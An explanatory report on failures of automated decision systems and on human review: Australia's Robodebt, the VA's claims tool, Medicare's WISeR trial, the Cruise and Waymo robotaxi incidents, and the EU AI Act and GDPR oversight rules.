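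Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Some of them may have been overpaid, but an averaged income couldn't show which ones. The commission's report, which Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, describes people as "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

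### Why warnings and rulings did not stop the scheme

In 2014, before the first letter went out, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging of this kind did not fit the law, which required the department to work out income fortnight by fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year still said the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2018 a draft from an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, and the department never obtained a final version. In 2024 an official inquiry found that a former head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had breached the public service code 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to the minister.

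The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined four checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not": the lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner. The tribunal came closest because, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, its members struck down income averaging in numerous cases. But these were first-tier decisions, which each settled one person's debt and usually remained unpublished. The department generally accepted them rather than appeal to the second tier, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore, and it continued to average other people's income.

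Each successful appeal therefore cancelled one wrong debt but left in place the rule that had produced it. Lawyers had no easy way to learn that other people had already won on the same point. The government had also included the expected savings in its budget, so abandoning the rule would have left a gap.

The department found it harder to limit the effect of a court judgment. In 2019 a legal aid organisation brought two test cases. The department wiped the first woman's debt before the court could rule on it. In the second case, brought for Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November that the debt was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary for staff and the public by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, covers the events of 2020, when the government settled a class action and decided to reduce every debt based on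 averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the royal commission had uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have when they first settled.

Officials had the legal advice before the scheme began, and individual recipients knew at once that the figures were wrong. The scheme continued for so long mainly because the people who knew either lacked the power to stop it or did not use the power they had.

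### Evidence for veterans' claims

A US veteran seeking disability compensation has to show that a condition exists and that military service caused it. The law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to help gather the evidence. Failure to do so is called a duty-to-assist error, such as when the VA sends a claim for a decision without a needed medical examination.

In December 2021 the VA introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support. It collects the veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. It also judges whether the evidence is sufficient and orders an examination if it is not. A human rater uses the summary to decide how severe the condition is, how far it stems from military service, and how much to pay. A rater who relies on the summary can miss a record the tool left out. If the tool wrongly judges the evidence sufficient,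 the rater gets the file without an examination that might have supported the claim.

KSL published an investigation of the tool by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before it began using the tool, and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%.

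The department's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the rise to the number of denials that veterans took to a higher-level review, which had quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

More reviews would reveal more errors even if the quality of decisions stayed the same. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so a fourfold increase in reviews could explain about three-quarters of the rise. It may explain less, because this kind of review began only in 2019 and some of the growth probably came before fiscal 2021, when the error count starts. But extra reviews alone can't explain why reviewers returned a larger share of decisions. If they had reviewed four times as many decisions of the same kind and quality, the share would have stayed near 23%. Slaven did not address this when The Beam asked.

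Something other than volume must have changed, but not necessarily the software. A 2022 law extended benefits to veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic substances, bringing many new claims and new rules on when an examination was necessary. Veterans' lawyers may have got better at choosing which denials to challenge. The VA's published figures don't separate the tool's mistakes from those made by staff, so the rise in errors after 2021 is weak evidence about the tool.

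Better evidence comes from employees at offices in Chicago, Louisville and Puerto Rico, who told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details and failed to extract critical evidence. In a 2025 case, the VA had refused an asthma claim without providing an asthma examination, and an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. In a 2024 case, the department had proposed cutting a veteran's compensation for hearing loss after an automated system failed to find relevant evidence in the file. These accounts show that the tool makes mistakes of the kind the VA counts, but not how many it makes or whether staff would make fewer without it.

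The department could check whether the tool increases returns, because it extended the tool to new offices and conditions at different times. It could compare the return rate for conditions the tool already handled with the rate for those it did not yet handle. If returns rose mainly where the department had just introduced the tool, that would be much stronger evidence than the national total. The question is becoming more urgent because the tool was involved in up to 50,000 decisions a month by April 2026, and the VA plans to use it on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

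### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare pays for most treatments without prior approval. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of prior approval called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The agency had reason to worry about waste. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal, rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

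Six technology companies review the requests, one in each state. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026), a doctor sends the patient's records to the company, which compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules, normally within three days. A doctor can instead treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it.

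Software can approve a request by itself, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes "auto-approvals" as the aim wherever possible. But a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal before the company issues it. A clinician also conducts every review of a claim for treatment already given, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The rules therefore require human review where a mistake could deny a patient treatment. A wrong approval mainly costs Medicare money, though an unnecessary operation can also hurt someone.

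The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request, but they lose that payment if the refusal is reversed on a new request or on appeal. They also bear the cost of processing repeated requests and can collect only once per patient for a given treatment, which gives them some reason to decide correctly the first time. But a company keeps its payment for a wrong refusal if the patient gives up. Poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records of the pilot program (EFF, 2026).

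### Delays and doubtful refusals

The first months went badly. CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters, which became public in October through EFF's lawsuit.

| Company and state | What CMS found | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said most causes were resolved |
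| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extension to 5 February | None released |

Other records show even longer waits, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. Because the agency would not delay the launch, the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Even so, an Ohio practice complained of waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that a doctor needs to submit a claim. CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for fixing its missed deadlines,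 according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

The effect on patients is best documented in Washington, where the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* (Cantwell, 2026), a report by a Democratic senator who opposes the trial, gives the results. Procedures that patients used to complete within about two weeks took four to eight weeks. One patient, Michael Edgerly, was a 78-year-old former mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. Virtix refused him a spinal injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request, so the first answer alone must have taken about three weeks.

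Most of these failures involved portals, letters and backlogs, which could occur in a hurried programme without any AI. Evidence of AI mistakes is thinner. An Arizona doctor told KFF Health News that he had requested an injection in a patient's neck, but the refusal discussed procedures in the mid-back. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, had written four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. Software could make that mistake by detecting the word "numbness" and missing the "no", but a tired reviewer could make it too. The chief executive of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. If the companies followed the rules, a clinician either made these mistakes or failed to catch them. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expected clinicians to miss such mistakes,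 since busy clinicians often defer to a machine's recommendation.

Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and together with another company it refused over 20,000. CMS chose treatments that it believed doctors overused, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove error. But the coverage rules have not changed, so a doctor whose requests are suddenly refused is entitled to an explanation. Washington hospitals said many refusals came without a clear one.

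Abe Sutton, who directs the part of CMS that runs WISeR, told KFF Health News that the trial aims "to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", and that the payment backlogs were being resolved. Asked about suspected AI errors, he said only that the agency appreciated feedback and would use it to help doctors understand the process. But doctors misunderstanding the process would not explain a refusal based on numbness that the patient didn't have.

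A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* found that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the six states in the first half of 2026, relative to the rest of the country, and the other listed treatments fell by 19.5%. Co-author Hannah Neprash says in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) that nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study measures the overall effect of requiring approval, so it can't isolate AI's contribution.

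Congress may decide the trial's future before researchers can answer that. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice creating WISeR substantially affects the rights of patients and doctors, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. A Senate motion to take up repealing the notice failed by 46 votes to 50 in July, and the temporary funding that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December.

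### How a person gets a wrong decision corrected

| | Robodebt | Veterans' claims | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Recipient | Veteran, often with a lawyer | Usually the doctor |
| First step | Send payslips or ask for an internal review | Ask for a higher-level review | Send a new request |
| Next step | Tribunal | Board of Veterans' Appeals | Formal appeal, but only after treatment and a refused claim |
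| Cost of waiting | Repayments or debt collectors | Months without compensation | Pain, or the risk of a bill |

Robodebt was hardest on people without records. The quickest way to correct a debt required documents from years earlier, and people who had worked several short jobs were the most likely to receive a false debt and had the most payslips to find. The tribunal could set a debt aside without these documents, because it could hold the department to its duty to prove the debt, but recipients had to know that and persist through an internal review first.

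A veteran who asks for a higher-level review cannot add new evidence. A senior reviewer looks again at the same file, and if they notice that an examination is missing, the claim goes back so the VA can obtain it. The veteran then waits for a second decision and, if they win, can usually receive backdated payments. Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine in The Beam's investigation, first applied in November 2024 and was still posting about newly admitted errors in January 2026. He eventually won compensation for some of the rejected conditions, though his account does not show whether the tool had handled his claim.

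In principle, WISeR offers the quickest way to challenge a refusal. A doctor can resubmit a request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty, and the company again has three days to answer. The company that refused the first request handles both steps, and it loses its payment if it reverses the refusal.

A formal appeal goes to a different contractor, one of the regional firms that process Medicare's claims, but a patient can't appeal the refusal of a request. According to the Texas contractor in Cohere Health's *Medicare Novitas What Happens After Submission*, appeal rights begin once the doctor has provided the treatment anyway and Medicare has refused the claim. Before providing it, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to pay. Patients who can't afford to risk the price of spinal surgery therefore have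 to keep asking the same company instead of getting an independent decision. Edgerly was willing to pay for his injection himself but could not get it while the dispute continued. Cantwell's report calls the challenge by Edgerly's doctor an appeal, but it was probably a new request, since Edgerly had not yet had the treatment.

### What appeals leave out

Private Medicare plans have used prior approval for much longer. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these plans' refusals in 2023, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). Out of every 1,000 refusals, 117 led to an appeal and about 96 of those changed. About 10% of all refusals were wrong if the 883 that nobody appealed were all correct, and about 82% if those were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The appeals can't narrow that range, because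 people don't choose at random whether to appeal. Doctors are more likely to fight for a strong case, and some refusals change only because the doctor adds a missing document.

The same selection explains how the VA can cite high accuracy while reviewers return a third of the decisions they see. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94%, based on a sample of individual conditions in both approved and denied claims. If 6,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and 40% of the veterans with a wrong decision ask for a review but only 5% of the others do, reviewers would see 2,400 wrong decisions and 4,700 right ones. About 34% of the decisions they reviewed would then be wrong, close to the actual return rate of 35%. The other 3,600 wrong decisions would never be counted as errors. Accuracy per condition also overstates accuracy for a whole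 claim. If a veteran lists five conditions and each has an independent 94% chance of a correct decision, the chance that all five are correct is 73%.

People who leave before receiving a refusal don't appear in the figures. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for his spinal injections. When his clinic asked him to make another trip for the paperwork, he didn't go, and he told KFF Health News that he might get future treatment in Kansas. If he does, WISeR's records will show one fewer injection but won't show that anything went wrong.

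Appeals also expose only wrongful denials, because patients don't challenge approvals for treatment they didn't need. Innovaccer's plan to approve everything could therefore have produced thousands of wrong decisions without a single appeal, and an agency that judged its software by successful appeals would have found no errors.

To estimate the real error rate, an agency has to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions, including approvals, against the original records. The VA's accuracy figure comes from a sample of that kind, but people can learn little about the tool from a national average unless the department separately reports results for the claims the tool handled. CMS says it audits the companies' decisions. But according to a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), CMS had not released comprehensive data on the trial by June 2026.

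Appeals are more useful for finding a faulty rule, if someone reads the reasons for the decisions as well as counting the results. In many Robodebt cases the tribunal rejected averaging itself, and its reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based on an average. The department could have suspended the method after the first few rulings and checked the remaining debts without waiting for more appeals.

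## Driverless taxis: a dragged pedestrian and a fleet stalled by a blackout

A person has weeks or months to contest a wrong benefit decision, but a driverless taxi's wrong decision can injure someone within seconds. Companies therefore give the cars fallback actions, such as stopping, pulling over or asking remote staff for help. In two San Francisco cases, the fallback action did harm. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman and then pulled over without waiting for advice from remote staff, dragging her along the road. In December 2025, taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, blocked streets during a power cut while they waited for advice.

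### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

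The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the taxi's data, in a review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
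| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that by Exponent's own figures, braking the moment she landed in the lane would have prevented the impact, though the software would have had no time to recognise her. He is more critical of how the software handled the preceding seconds. It had tracked the woman since before she reached the crossing, and it checked whether her path or the Nissan's would cross the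 taxi's. It did not check whether she and the Nissan might collide, so the taxi did not slow down when they did.

### How a safety routine became harmful

The software detected the collision but misidentified which part of the car had hit the woman. It inferred the point of contact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The laser sensors it used for this detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.

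A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, which the software ranked as less severe, the taxi was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop, away from traffic. Engineers call this a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that should make a further crash less likely. Moving over is sensible after a scrape, because another vehicle might hit a car left in the middle of the road, but it was one of the worst things the taxi could do with a person under its wheels.

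The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this routine should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. The taxi would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct. Recognising the woman as a pedestrian would not have helped, because the collision software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

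As in many of the failed agent runs, evidence of the mistake was available. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and a front wheel spun as her body resisted the movement. The taxi eventually stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software classified as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

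### What remote staff could and could not do

The taxi paused for a twentieth of a second before it moved again, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact. By then the taxi was already pulling over, and their video was slightly delayed. Even someone who understood the scene immediately would have had perhaps four seconds to act.

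The assistants had more time to help after the crash, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise had called the emergency services. A bystander made the call, and crews arrived eight minutes after the crash. The crews used the taxi's communication link to ask the assistants to keep the car still.

Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. He suspects Cruise's designers were in a hurry to clear the road because the company's taxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

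The response to a collision in January 2026 was closer to what Koopman recommends. A child ran out between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the taxi stopped in its lane, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the taxi to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

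### What Cruise told regulators

People at Cruise learned of the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and at 3:45 a.m. the crisis team received a message that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew before the company briefed regulators later that day.

The staff who gave the briefings planned to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise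 recalled 950 cars on 2 November.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no proof of intent to mislead. The firm did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) notes that its clients were Cruise and General Motors.

Only the missing fact pointed to the software. Without it, officials heard about a hit-and-run driver who had thrown a woman in front of a taxi, which gave them little reason to demand a repair. The California fleet kept running for another 22 days. Cruise could have parked the cars itself, but its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". He had some grounds for this, since it was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and a repeat within three weeks was unlikely. But the regulators had to judge that risk themselves without knowing how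 the taxi behaved after a collision.

The chief executive later resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman thinks the poor disclosure did more than the crash to shut down the service.

### Waymo's cars in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to a Waymo filing, 829 of the company's cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

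Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

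The trouble took hours to build up. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had handled the early part of the outage with few problems, but requests mounted in the evening. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The overload also affected the phone line that Waymo runs for emergency crews. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Fire crews therefore couldn't count on Waymo to move a stalled taxi out of their way.

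How much harm this did is uncertain. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cites three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but says its records don't give a full picture. Waymo told the state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but would not say how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

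### How the queue grows

In an invented example, remote staff can answer 60 requests an hour. When 40 arrive, they cope easily. When 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 140 every hour:

| Hours at 200 requests an hour | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | 280 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 3 | 420 | 7 hours |

The delay also continues after the power returns. If that happens after three hours and requests fall back to 40 an hour, staff reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour and need 21 hours to clear it. A real backlog would shrink faster, because many requests would no longer matter once the lights were working. It also can't exceed the number of cars, since a car already waiting doesn't join the queue twice. But every car in the queue is stopped in a road, where it may block other traffic.

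Cars could produce that many requests without being overly cautious. If most of the 7,000 crossings happened between noon and 11 p.m., there were about 640 an hour. One request for every ten crossings would have been enough to overwhelm the staff in the example, even without the usual requests.

### Why extra staff would not have been enough

Remote help is economical because cars normally need it at different times and for different reasons. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every 20 hours on average, or 40 requests an hour in total. If the cars' problems are independent, the number will exceed 60 in only about one hour in 800, so a small team that can answer 60 requests an hour can look after the whole fleet. If a blackout makes all 800 cars request help within the same hour, that team needs more than 13 hours to answer them. The requests are then correlated, like the errors of agents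 that run on the same model, and the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many people the company needs.

Waymo could keep enough staff for the worst hour, but most of them would have nothing to do on almost all other days. It could also take cars off the road while the queue is still short. In the example, a manager would have had 13 minutes to act before the queue reached 30 cars.

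Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by updating the software across its fleet, so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This deals with the cause of the backlog, but it removes a second opinion at junctions where a car would previously have asked for one. In effect, the company makes one decision about the outage instead of hundreds of separate ones, so if the new behaviour is wrong for some kind of junction, every car will make the same mistake there. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency crews, but its account gives no figures for how far requests should fall.

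Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. This fits Waymo's account, since each car did what its designers intended. He also suggested practice drills with city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Drills would be useful because the software update covers only power cuts, and an earthquake or a large fire could also make hundreds of cars send requests for help.

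Designers could draw opposite lessons from the two San Francisco cases, because Cruise's taxi should have waited and Waymo's taxis waited too long. A car that has just hit someone has good reason to stay still, since moving may do terrible harm and waiting will usually block only one lane. One car waiting at a dark traffic light is also harmless, but hundreds waiting at once can cause harm. Designers should therefore test a fallback action with the whole fleet using it at the same time.

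### School buses and a wrong answer from a person

Remote staff can answer promptly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arms were out. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Land Line reports that an assistant in Michigan replied "No" and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

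Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). As in the Cruise case, a routine meant to be helpful acted on a wrong reading of the scene. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

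Waymo finished updating the fleet in November 2025. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, so thousands may still have the fault if the update was incomplete. Waymo says it has received no citations for school bus violations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

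Waymo issued four other recalls in 2026. The details below come from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) for May, Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) for June, and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* for November.

| Recall | Cars | Problem | Known incidents |
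|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | An empty car entered a flooded road |
| June | 3,871 | Driving into closed freeway construction zones | At least 13 |
| November | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 11, with no collisions |
| November | 4,488 | Ignoring an officer's signal to stop once the officer was out of view | One collision |

Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after more than one attempt to prevent it. On 6 November the company restricted where its cars could drive, but three days later three more entered a closed lane. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

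In the collision that led to the other November recall, a taxi correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the taxi moved off and hit a car. The Cruise software had similarly lost track of a woman a few feet away. A human driver would normally remember both the officer and the woman after losing sight of them.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

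Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

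The difference varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, there would be only two or three crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change the result greatly.

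Waymo's own researchers reached similar conclusions in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers eleven types of crash. Waymo reports that crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, and injury crashes at junctions 96% less frequent. In its latest analysis, which covers more than 220 million miles to March 2026, the company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (Waymo (2026)).

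Injury figures for driverless taxis are low partly because a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied taxis, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removes about two-fifths of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the lower number of crashes, however. Jang also found that in serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

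Jang's study also gives a reason to be wary of companies' own descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. When an AI model was given only the company's written account, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the way companies frame their reports. The IIHS researchers had to rely on such accounts to decide which crashes were serious enough to count.

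Crash rates leave out most of what went wrong with Waymo's cars in these cases. They don't count a taxi that blocks a fire engine or passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and an average rate doesn't show whether many cars failed at once, as they did in the blackout. The IIHS comparison also excludes freeways. Waymo did not operate on them during the study period, but its cars later drove into closed freeway lanes.

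## Human review as a legal duty, and how well reviewers catch errors

When a Waymo taxi in Austin sent remote staff a question about a school bus, a person gave the wrong answer. Laws in Europe and some American states require people to check certain automated decisions, on the assumption that the reviewers will usually be right. Controlled experiments give reasons to doubt this assumption, at least when reviewers have little time and no evidence beyond the machine's own output.

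### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Others are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

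- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work. If each reviewer caught half the false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch three-quarters.

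Article 14 covers the design of the system, which must include a way to stop it, while Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it. That organisation must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, so the overseers must be allowed to stop the system. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

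Neither article limits how many cases one person may review or sets the share of errors that person should catch. On automation bias, the law requires only awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the law, by focusing on builders, neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A company could teach its staff what automation bias is and still give them far too many cases to check.

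None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

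The rules will cover a system already in use before those dates only if its design changes significantly, so a private employer's old hiring tool might never have to comply. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already prohibits fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, according to the National Law Review. Exceptions include when the person consents or when a contract makes the decision necessary.

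In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for companies to get round the law by having an employee sign each decision. A lender had refused a man credit because of his SCHUFA score, and he asked the agency how it had calculated the score, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision.

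The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the credit agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22.

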